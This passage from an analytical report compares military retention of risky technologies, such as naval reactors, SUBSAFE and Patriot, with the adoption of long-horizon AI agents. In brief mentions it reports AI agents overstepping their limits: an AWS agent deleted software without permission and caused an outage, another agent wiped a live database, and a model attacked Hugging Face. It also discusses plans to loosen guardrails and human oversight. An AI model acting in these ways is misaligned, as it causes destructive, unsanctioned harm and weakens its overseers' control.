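Armed forces also drop capabilities that cost too much for what they do. The United States spent 15 years and about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. The shielding needed to protect the crew would have made the aircraft very heavy, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material over a town. Aerial refueling extended the range of ordinary bombers, and long-range missiles took over part of the bombers' job. President Kennedy canceled the program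 in 1961, before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power.

The SR-71 spy plane flew at more than three times the speed of sound, and no enemy ever shot one down. The Air Force still retired it in 1990 because it was expensive to run and satellites could do much of the same work. Congress paid to bring a few back in the mid-1990s, but the Air Force retired them for good in 1998.

These two aircraft test the assumption that rivalry makes a military keep whatever it has, but they don't show what happens after civilian withdrawal, since neither had a civilian market. Kennedy canceled the bomber at the height of the Cold War, while the Soviet Union was working on one too, because cheaper substitutes existed. Militaries could likewise drop an agent that works alone for days in favor of several short runs with a person checking in between.

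The Navy made a similar choice about its own nuclear ships. GAO's *Nuclear or Conventional Power for Surface Combatant Ships?* (1977) reported that most military experts agreed that submarines and large aircraft carriers should have reactors, but were divided over the smaller ships that escort the carriers. Nuclear escorts were more capable but more expensive than conventional ones, and Navy analysts couldn't quantify many of the benefits. The Navy retired all nine of its nuclear escorts in the 1990s.

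The Navy now wants to reverse that decision. Trevithick (2026), in *Nuclear-Powered Trump Class Battleships Will Reverse One Of The Navy’s “Largest Mistakes”*, reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, told Congress in May 2026 that a planned class of battleships would have reactors, though in January he had suggested that nuclear propulsion would take too long. The first ship would cost about $17 billion and enter service no earlier than 2036, so a later government could easily cancel it. The Navy can consider the idea only because it kept building reactors for carriers and submarines.

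### Machines and model weights

All of these cases concern machines, which are much harder to keep than a copy of an AI model's weights. To keep nuclear submarines, for example, the Navy also had to keep shipyards, fuel plants and schools. These cases therefore probably make retention alone look harder than it would be for AI.

These precedents also make it look easier for militaries to keep a technology to themselves than it would be with AI. After the airlines retired Concorde, nobody else could get one by copying a file, but criminals and rival states can copy any AI model weights that they steal or that a developer publishes.

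Age also matters more for AI than for naval reactors. Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, told the Senate that the Navy had recently refueled two submarines with reactor cores that had been stored for several decades. The cores still worked as designed, but an old hacking agent might fail against newer defenses.

### Naval Reactors

The nuclear fleet is also the strongest evidence that a military can run a dangerous technology safely. US warships have traveled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the office responsible, Naval Reactors, in 1948 and ran it until 1982. Its director in 2003, Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman, told Congress that the fleet had never had a reactor accident (*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, 2003).

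When Rickover retired, President Reagan signed an order that preserved his unusual powers for his successors. The order, which has the force of law and appears in U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, puts one director in charge of naval reactors in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, serves for eight years, has direct access to both secretaries, and sets and enforces the safety standards. In December 2025, Congress wrote the order's legal force into the law on the armed forces, as U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) records.

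Each of these rules addresses a common weakness. A director with technical authority can reject an unsafe repair even if the fleet needs the ship. A director who stays for eight years will probably still be there when today's shortcuts cause trouble, whereas most senior officers move on after two or three. Direct access prevents officials in between from keeping bad news from the top.

According to Bowman, about 50 of the 380 headquarters staff reported directly to him, as did the captains of nuclear ships on matters concerning the reactor. If his engineers disagreed, they brought both sides to him. He made the final decision on every officer who joined the program. Many of the staff stayed for their whole careers, so an engineer who helped design a component might be responsible for it years later. A small group of safety analysts, he said, checked that the organization was not gradually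 accepting dangers as normal.

Naval Reactors designs the Navy's reactors, oversees their operation and regulates them, so it is not independent in the usual sense. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian power plants but not the Navy's reactors, while the civilian ship Savannah needed a license from the Atomic Energy Commission. The Navy formally has weaker outside oversight than a civilian owner, which is consistent with the forecast, but it has an excellent safety record.

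Much of the testimony about that record comes from the admirals who ran the program, but a serious reactor accident would be hard to hide. The Navy also has strong reasons to avoid one, because its sailors live beside the reactors and its ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries. Many of those ports would probably close to its ships after an accident. The Navy would therefore bear a large share of the harm, unlike the owner of a hacking agent in a foreign network.

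An agent would also be hard to run the way Rickover ran reactors. Bowman could rely on engineers who averaged 25 years in the program because reactors change slowly. A developer may replace an AI model less than a year after releasing it, so engineers can't build up comparable experience with it.

### SUBSAFE

The loss of USS Thresher shows how much depended on this one office. The submarine sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, its reactor plant met exacting standards, but shipyard workers had treated the standards for the rest of the vessel as goals. The written requirements for the two parts were fairly similar, but the navy had built them with different levels of care.

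*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the Navy's best reconstruction of how the submarine Thresher sank. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. At its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them, on condition that the work did not delay the ship, and found 14 percent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints could have been defective. The Navy believes that at least one burst and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice in the air pipes prevented the crew from blowing water out of the ballast tanks quickly enough to rise.

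The Navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. The program covers only the parts that keep water out and let a submarine return to the surface. The Navy must certify the design, materials, construction and testing of those parts before the submarine can operate without restrictions. Workers sign records of each weld and test. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence and keeps them for the life of the vessel. It won't certify work without this evidence, even if the work is good. Anyone who later opens a certified system has to document the repair the same way.

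Three separate offices share control. Program managers handle cost and schedule, technical authorities set the standards and decide on exceptions, and a safety office audits everyone. A program manager who is running late therefore can't waive a requirement to save time.

Rear Admiral Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, and only one in the next 40 years. That boat, Scorpion, was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program. The comparison somewhat overstates the program's effect, because many of the early losses were primitive boats or happened during the Second World War. The Navy lost three submarines between the end of that war and the start of SUBSAFE, or about one every six years. One loss in 40 years is still a large improvement, though better technology must account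 for part of it.

The program also nearly decayed. A thorough review in the mid-1980s found that people had become complacent after years of success and were again beginning to treat standards as goals, as they had before the loss of Thresher. The Navy found the problem because it had ordered the review before another submarine sank, and it set up the separate safety office in 1985.

Both admirals were speaking to the House Science Committee in 2003, after NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia. The committee was looking to a military service for lessons on how to make a civilian agency safer, so the military does not always have the weaker safety culture.

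### Soviet submarines

The Soviet navy had similar reactors but a much worse safety record. Holbert cites a count of 14 reactor accidents on submarines, 13 of them on Soviet or Russian vessels. Six involved a loss of coolant, and five involved an uncontrolled start-up caused by operator error. Nine damaged the reactor core. Eight men died of radiation sickness after repairing a cooling failure on K-19 in 1961, and a coolant accident on K-27 killed nine in 1968. In 1985, an uncontrolled chain reaction during the refueling of K-431's reactor caused an explosion that killed ten workers.

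Both navies faced the same rivalry, and in both the crews were the first at risk from an accident, so neither factor can explain why the Soviet navy damaged so many reactors and the other none. The Soviet navy started later and was trying to catch up, which may have encouraged it to put immature designs to sea. The World Nuclear Association dates Soviet improvement to the late 1970s, when safety became a high priority for the third generation of reactors. The known accidents all happened on older types.

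Secrecy probably slowed learning, and it extended beyond the navy. The icebreaker Lenin, owned by a civilian state agency, lost coolant during maintenance in 1965, and part of its fuel melted. Two years later its operators dumped the damaged fuel and the whole reactor compartment in Arctic waters. The Russian government declassified the dumping only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Holbert could find no official public explanation of the accident.

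### Two theories of accidents

Researchers have argued for decades about whether good organization can make a dangerous technology safe. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which had far fewer accidents than the group expected. Their work became known as high-reliability theory, which holds that organizations can avoid serious accidents if leaders put safety first, backups cover for failed parts, trained people on the spot can act on problems, and everyone constantly learns from mistakes and exercises.

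The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have many parts that interact in ways nobody foresaw, and a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Backups can make matters worse, because they add parts and encourage people to take more risks.

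Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These weapons were a favorable case for high-reliability theory, since the danger was obvious and money was plentiful, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive toward the runway to stop them. A few days later, radar operators mistakenly reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida because a test tape was running when a satellite came over the horizon.

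In another of his cases, a safety measure created a new danger. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, to report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice. If there had been a nuclear explosion, commanders could have mistaken the accident for an attack on the base.

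Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. He also found that the organizations often played down their failures, partly to avoid blame, and so missed chances to learn. Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that no weapon ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion and no false alarm started a war. The record can support either theory because a near miss is evidence both of danger and that the last safeguard worked.

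The submarine cases suggest a way to partly resolve the dispute. Bowman described the Navy's reactors as simple, conservative and largely self-regulating, so good engineering had removed some of the complexity that worried Perrow before the crews took over. Nobody has managed this with long-horizon agents. They choose their own steps in networks they have not seen, and they can copy a mistake to many machines before a person notices. On Perrow's account, that is close to the worst combination. High-reliability theory gives more reason for hope, but it requires long practice with a system whose behavior people know well.

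### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air defense system resembles today's agents more closely, because its software identifies targets and can fire on them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery's crew had less than a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

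The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in 2005. It found that Patriot had done well against Iraqi missiles, but that its operators had been trained to trust the software. The electronic system for recognizing friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. With so many batteries and aircraft in the same area, there were millions of possible observations of friendly planes, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

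These deaths were on the military's own side but outside the service that operated the system. An Army unit operated it in each case, and the dead belonged to the Royal Air Force and the US Navy. The Navy's reactor crews, by comparison, live close to the reactors they run. Whether a military is harmed by its own system's failure may therefore depend on which part of it owns the system, and an agent that one command releases into a shared network could easily damage another command's systems.

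### Are AI developers lowering the military's standards?

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers outside the armed forces are eroding the strict safety standards that defense inherited from the nuclear age. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

The argument begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that engineers could estimate how many people a reactor might kill, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives had to decide how many deaths were tolerable. That decision sets a risk threshold, a level above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target far below that.

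Engineers then have to show that a system stays within its threshold. One common scale, the safety integrity level, rates how reliably a protective function works when needed. The function may fail at most one time in ten at the lowest level and one time in 10,000 at the highest. A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a particular system meets its target in a particular setting.

Khlaaf and West contend that AI companies have kept established safety terms but changed what they mean. They criticize Google DeepMind's safety framework for using a safety case to set a target, when the target should come first. Other companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying how large or how likely. Developers also search for harmful outputs by "red-teaming" a general model, which reveals little about how it would perform in a specific weapon or command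 post. They justify this looser approach by citing a race with China, and the Pentagon has accepted much of the approach. In late 2024, the Pentagon replaced its generative AI task force with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

Khlaaf and West's criticism of missing thresholds is convincing, because a model can become much more capable without anyone deciding how often it is allowed to break into the wrong company's database. They also doubted that general AI models had proved useful in war. The network tests of 2026 have weakened that part of their case, but more capable agents make the lack of a threshold more serious.

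Khlaaf and West's account of the past is too favorable. The Air Force had demanding rules for nuclear weapons when a bear nearly caused its fighters to take off, and Thresher's builders had written standards to follow for the pipe joints. Khlaaf and West note that Starr himself thought military organizations gave too much weight to the survival of the state and too little to individual lives. Some parts of defense, such as Naval Reactors, did apply the strict thresholds that Khlaaf and West admire, but elsewhere those thresholds existed mostly on paper.

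Some developers also want to accept an AI system once it makes fewer mistakes than an average person doing the same job. Khlaaf and West reject this standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. A commander with a tired crew and a minute to decide would still want to know whether the crew or the system is wrong more often. Error rates and the way a system fails both matter, since a system with a low average error rate can make the same rare mistake everywhere at once.

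Khlaaf and West point out that military standards often influence civilian ones, and vice versa. If they are right, the main problem may be that lower thresholds in defense spread to power grids and policing, rather than a gap between civilian and military safety. Agents would then become less safe in both military and civilian use, without civilians having given up anything.

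## Who uses long-horizon agents now

In late 2026, long-horizon agents were finishing more civilian work at lower prices, whereas the forecast starts with civilians giving them up for at least some kinds of work. Where civilians did pull back, no military is known to have taken over what they dropped.

### Civilian work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how much paid freelance work an AI agent can do from start to finish. It uses 240 real projects, such as 3D product models, architectural plans and animated videos. The median project had taken a professional about 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's instructions and files, works without help and hands in a finished product. Human evaluators compare the product with the professional's version, and the agent's score is the share of projects where they judge that a reasonable client would find its work at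 least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, nearly twice the score of any other model compared in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A client would still reject most of its work, and somebody has to check every project because nobody knows in advance which ones will fail. But the agent can work for hours without supervision between checks, and the forecast is that civilians will give up this unsupervised work.

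Software companies have gone furthest in handing work to agents. In October 2026 Anthropic told investors that its models had produced more than 90 percent of the code its staff contributed in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Engineers there now spend more of their time directing and reviewing. The share of code is a poor measure of delegation, since an engineer can dictate every step and have the model write the code. A better measure is the share of work the model leads. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. That estimate was based on ratings by the company's own models. Anthropic is also an unusual customer, because it doesn't pay list prices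 and its staff know the models' weaknesses better than a bank's staff would.

Prices have also fallen. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in September. Anthropic had introduced these prices in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said they were less than half what it charged for Mythos Preview. With the September release, it also charged 75 percent less for rereading text that the model had already processed.

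The discount on rereading matters most for long runs, because an agent rereads the record of its work before each new step. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question saves almost nothing. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps, and at each step rereads 100,000 tokens on average and writes 1,000. Over the run, it rereads 50 million tokens and writes half a million. If rereading cost $1 per million tokens before the discount (an assumed price), the run would have cost $50 for rereading and $25 for writing. The discount cuts the cost of rereading to $12.50 and the total from $75 to $37.50, leaving aside any new material the agent takes in.

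### Where civilians have pulled back

Civilians had retreated in some way by each of the four routes by December 2026, but none of these cases amounts to military retention.

| Case | Route | What civilians lost | What defense kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canceled agent projects | Cost | Individual projects, while the products stayed on sale | Nothing that civilians can't buy |
| Insurers' exclusions for AI | Liability | Some cover for losses caused by AI | No known case |
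| Waymo's freeway ban | Regulation | Driverless freeway rides | No comparable service |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Developer's safety policy | Open sale of the version with fewer safeguards | No known exclusive version |

In the best-known forecast of cancellations, the research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. These cancellations would not necessarily mean that companies were giving up on agents, because a company can cancel a disappointing project and buy a better product the next year. Gartner also predicted that agents would make 15 percent of everyday work decisions by 2028, compared with none in 2024.

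Accidents have not driven sellers away either. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) describes how Kiro, an agent from Amazon Web Services, reportedly tried to upgrade a piece of software by deleting it and starting again. Kiro did not need a person's permission to do this, and it caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon Web Services later won Army work on cybersecurity agents that October.

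Some insurers have been more cautious. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from company policies. A business without cover bears more of the harm itself, which raises s in the formula for deciding whether to deploy an agent. The exclusions could therefore push cautious firms to give up unsupervised agents, but they are not evidence that any firm has done so. Meanwhile, the start-up Armilla began selling cover for AI failures through Lloyd's of London in 2025.

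If firms abandoned agents for lack of insurance, the military would have an advantage, because the US government generally pays for its own losses instead of buying insurance. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, also lets the Pentagon promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. A supplier that could no longer insure an agent for civilian customers might still be able to sell it to the Army.

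The Waymo case is the closest to a withdrawal. On 11 November 2026, California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to pass the patrol cars blocking the way. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The company lost only this one use of the technology, which it may well get back, and its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

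No army was running driverless cars on public freeways when the ban came, and starting would be hard. Waymo's latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate. Steckler (2026) points out in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that nobody has comparable data for the unfamiliar places where an army might fight. Even Waymo relies on remote staff in the United States and the Philippines to guide its cars through difficult situations.

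Restricted release most resembles the forecast, because a developer holds back a powerful product on safety grounds. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models come in pairs. *Claude Fable 5.2* covers the latest pair, which share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. The filters on Fable 5 were safety classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests and answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The public can therefore buy most of the model's capabilities, but access is restricted for work the classifiers would interfere with, such as finding ways to break into software.

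Access has also widened since the invitation-only Mythos 5. By September vetted partners in cybersecurity and the life sciences could use Mythos 5.1. In November organizations in those fields, including civilian security firms, could apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards than Anthropic's ordinary models. The Pentagon, meanwhile, was removing the ordinary models because of a dispute over contract terms. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had already moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

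### GenAI.mil

Most military personnel access generative AI through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the site added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. All three may handle sensitive information but not classified information. More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors are eligible to use the site.

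Michael said that the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). He said all 1.5 million were using AI every day, but he was probably counting everyone who had ever tried GenAI.mil. A Department of War announcement in May put that total at 1.3 million. By September, the site had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026).

One official with access to GenAI.mil was much less impressed. At a defense conference in September, the official, who asked for anonymity, told Vincent about paying for Claude at home and doing in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, and the difference probably reflects slow government computers as well as the AI. The official complained that GenAI.mil did not work inside an email inbox and had no application programming interface (API), which lets other software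 send work to a model. The official also said, "I can't build agents."

The last complaint is hard to reconcile with what the Pentagon had already released. In March 2026, Google added Agent Designer, a tool that lets people create an agent by describing what they want in ordinary language, according to Kelly (2026), a Google vice president. The Department of War offered it to all 3 million personnel (*Launch of Agent Designer*). By mid-April they had built more than 103,000 agents, according to Breaking Defense. A July photograph in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) shows an Air Force captain teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

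The official may not have known about Agent Designer, or may have meant something more capable. Agent Designer's most popular agents draft routine documents, such as reports on the lessons of an exercise, for a person to review. A programmer with an API could build an agent that starts on its own, moves between several programs and continues overnight. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced an API for GenAI.mil by early December 2026, though it could have quietly given one to selected teams. The site's version of ChatGPT launched with chat, files, projects and customized assistants, with other features to follow.

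Usage figures also suggest light work. By mid-April, the 103,000 agents had been used in 1.1 million sessions, or about 11 per agent, where a session is one person using one agent once. The tool had been available for less than five weeks, so sessions averaged more than 220,000 a week, but the Pentagon gave the current rate as about 180,000. Some of the early use was probably curiosity. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page on Defense One, later put the number of agents at more than half a million, but that count doesn't show how many people still use the agents or how long the agents run.

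Some service members have gone further in their own time. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes dozens of agents that run around the clock on six graphics cards and a stack of small Apple computers in Nichols's basement. The agents look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it before resellers can. Nichols, who learned to command in the US military, gives them a goal and lets them work even when he is out of reach. He wants the Pentagon to organize its own agents the same way, under commanders who accept responsibility for the risks.

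Nichols acknowledges that agents perform unevenly. In METR's test records, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He thinks commanders should judge agents by their record on particular tasks, as they would a new recruit, and ignore the average time horizon. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when a supplier replaces the model every few months, because the record starts again each time.

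### Agents that watch for targets

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a program much closer to combat. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office leads the program with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The named suppliers are Palantir, which built the military's Maven targeting software, and Lumbra, a smaller company.

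Like a long-horizon agent, Agent Network keeps working without waiting for a request, but it has much less freedom. The Pentagon says that the network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders make every decision. The software might run for months, but each task takes seconds and then goes to a person. By contrast, ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned hacking software, is meant to carry out a whole chain of actions with minimal oversight.

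The Pentagon said it had launched Agent Network but also promised testing "throughout development and fielding", so the program was probably still some way from full use.

Faster options might not be what commanders need most. Steckler cites figures from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. Object-recognition software raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If both figures are right, the military could already process many more targets than it was hitting. Faster processing would put more pressure on the people who approve strikes, and on their superiors to relax the approval requirements.

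Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) includes a technical argument against relying on agents at all. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in July 2025 that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't reliably complete tasks that need more. This limits what a model can do in a single quick answer, but an agent can spend many tokens on a problem and pass exact calculations to ordinary software. The rise in the Remote Labor Index since Sikka wrote suggests that the limit is less of an obstacle in practice than he feared.

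A defense intelligence security official who was not directly involved in Agent Network told Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents, that tracking how each one performed was a major challenge, and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. This supports the claim about weak military oversight, though companies have the same difficulty. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that one firm's agent had wiped a live database.

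### Cyber agents in the Army

The military's clearest public use of agents for extended technical work is defending the Army's networks. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to train agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October, the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. Human Cyber Protection Teams defend military networks and look for intruders.

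"Mapped out" means less than it may seem to. The agents first practice in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network where mistakes do no damage. People check their work, retrain them and gradually let them into the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that none of the agents had "strayed" so far. This is encouraging but weak evidence. He didn't say how many runs there had been, and the agents have little room to stray because their jobs are narrow and a person reviews their work before they start the next task.

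Eubank also said his staff plan to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" as the agents learn. Army Cyber Command is therefore moving toward longer unsupervised runs, as are civilian companies. If an accident later made companies stop, the Army might have a trained force of agents and a reason to continue. That would be a fair test of the forecast, but it has not happened yet.

Through Project Griffin, a separate effort, the Army wants agents that can read data from its many network sensors and take defensive action faster than a human analyst could. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, reports that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from more than 100 applicants for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total.

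The buyers worried about safety at least as much as running costs. Lawrence reported in August that the Army, in its request for bids, asked for a complete record of every action and thresholds that administrators can adjust. A threshold sets the level of confidence required before the software responds in a particular way. For example, an administrator might let it block a suspicious file at 80 percent confidence but require 99 percent before it disconnects a headquarters. The Army also asked for a master switch that stops pending actions within seconds and an undo function for commands already carried out.

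These controls make sense because a defensive agent can hurt its owner. If it examines 100,000 harmless events a day and wrongly acts on one in a thousand, it interrupts legitimate work 100 times. An enemy could also take it over. Wayne Sok, the Army product manager, told vendors that if agents are "roaming around, and they're vulnerable", they make the network less safe. He described an OpenAI model's attack on the AI company Hugging Face as a reality check.

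A bank would set most of the same requirements. The Army behaves like a civilian buyer here because it would bear much of the harm from a failure itself, which is consistent with the economic argument. Its requirements for ECHOTRIBBLE are much looser, and failures there would mostly affect other people's computers. This contrast suggests that a military is more cautious when its own networks are at risk, though two programs from one service are too few to prove it.

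Griffin's design also allows for less supervision later. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future, even autonomously." His justification was that attackers already use AI. Fifteen technology companies had helped the Pentagon work through a scenario in which an enemy launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once. People could not review each response in time, so the Army would have to either let software act alone or accept more damage.

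### What slows the military down

Armed forces can be slow to adopt technology even when it promises an advantage. In a study published by the Carnegie Endowment in August 2026, Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses the case of autonomous drones to identify eight kinds of barriers to AI in the US military: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, political obstacles, industrial weakness, testing requirements, difficulty of integration, and oversight limits. He concludes that most American military AI still consists of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

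His best example of inertia is a fitness test. In 2013 the Army started designing a replacement for its old test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. It tried out a new version in 2017, made it official in 2022 and revised it again after complaints and intervention by Congress. The current test arrived in June 2025.

Drones also have physical limits. Leading models for recognizing objects perform about 30 percent worse on the small computers a drone can carry than in a laboratory. In Ukraine, AI guidance modules cost as little as $300, and AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. But every drone still needs at least one pilot. Some units have solved the problem of lost radio signals without autonomy by connecting the pilot to the drone with a fiber-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam.

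Software agents avoid many of these difficulties. They need no Chinese motors or batteries, and a command can copy them as often as it likes. Steckler acknowledges that they are easier to build and spread, but he expects them to face technical limits, institutional resistance and trouble connecting to existing systems. Even an agent with a capable model is of little use if it can't find or read the right records, and the Army official in charge of one AI program said in 2024 that its data was scattered and unlabeled.

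GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 to 2 million users in nine months, which is evidence that software can spread through the Pentagon much faster than Steckler's fitness test. But people could open the site in a browser and keep doing their jobs as before, whereas an agent that acts for days needs access to other systems, and somebody has to be responsible for what it does there.

These barriers could leave a military with few agents to keep if civilians give them up, unless a crisis speeds adoption. Steckler thinks a major war with a country like China would lower most of the barriers, but that some technical and industrial problems would take time to solve regardless of funding. But an organization that takes twelve years to change a fitness test may be equally slow to drop software once units depend on it. It could keep an agent for years out of habit, without assessing whether the agent was still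 worth the risk.

Steckler wants to keep some of the obstacles. He argues that cutting testing staff or leaving lethal decisions to machines could endanger soldiers and make them less willing to use AI. If he is right, some of the delay makes later use possible, because units will not rely on an agent they don't trust.

### Models for troops without a connection

Frontier models normally run in data centers, so soldiers can't reach them when the enemy jams their connection. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* describes several companies that want to solve this problem. Smack Technologies raised $32 million to train models on military data, and one set of its products is for remote battlefields. Another company, webAI, offers models that customers can run and control on their own equipment. The Army also has its own project, Project Aria, to develop AI for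 soldiers' everyday problems.

Andrew Markoff, a former Marine and co-founder of Smack, says general models can't plan a large operation. Planners have to bring aircraft, sensors and weapons together from around the world, with some tasks starting a set number of seconds after others. He says Claude and similar models can't do these time and distance calculations. But Markoff is selling an alternative, and a general model could pass the calculations to specialized software. His point about training data is stronger, because there is no record of a third world war to learn from.

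The investor Sherman Williams argues that a model "85% as capable" that runs on a poor battlefield network is better than a stronger one in a data center the troops can't reach. Data centers are also targets; Iran attacked an Amazon facility in Bahrain. The argument is convincing for short tasks, such as summarizing a captured document.

It is weaker for long-horizon agents, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for an agent that is right 98 percent of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some of their errors, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Still, the troops who would gain most from an agent that works alone for days may have to use the models least suited to that work.

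The supplier may also refuse to provide the better model. In early 2026 OpenAI said its contract for classified networks limited it to running models in the cloud, which would prevent anyone from building them directly into weapons. The start-ups don't have this restriction, and they can sell to units that need to run a model on site.

None of this shows militaries keeping a capability that civilians gave up, because civilians never had a battlefield planning model. The start-ups also depend on the civilian market. Williams says they adapt open-source models for military use rather than try to outdo OpenAI in training. Smack's $32 million would have covered less than a day of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026. If civilian developers stopped releasing better open models, these companies would have to keep using old ones or find far more money.

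### Who leads, and what classified work conceals

Civilians lead in long-horizon work that the public can observe, especially software development. The Army is closer behind in network defense, where it buys the technology from civilian companies. For example, World Wide Technology is working with Crogl to connect agents to the tools that Army cyber teams use. This will give those teams the kind of programming connection that GenAI.mil's ordinary users lack. Only the military uses AI to find targets for airstrikes, a use that never had a civilian market.

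In offensive hacking, the military might be ahead without anyone outside knowing. Its suppliers are mostly the same companies that supply businesses, so a secret program is unlikely to depend on a completely different kind of model, although a developer could give the government a new model before its public release. How the military runs the models it has is more uncertain. An agent that has no filters and takes thousands of steps between human checks could use the same weights as a product any company can buy.

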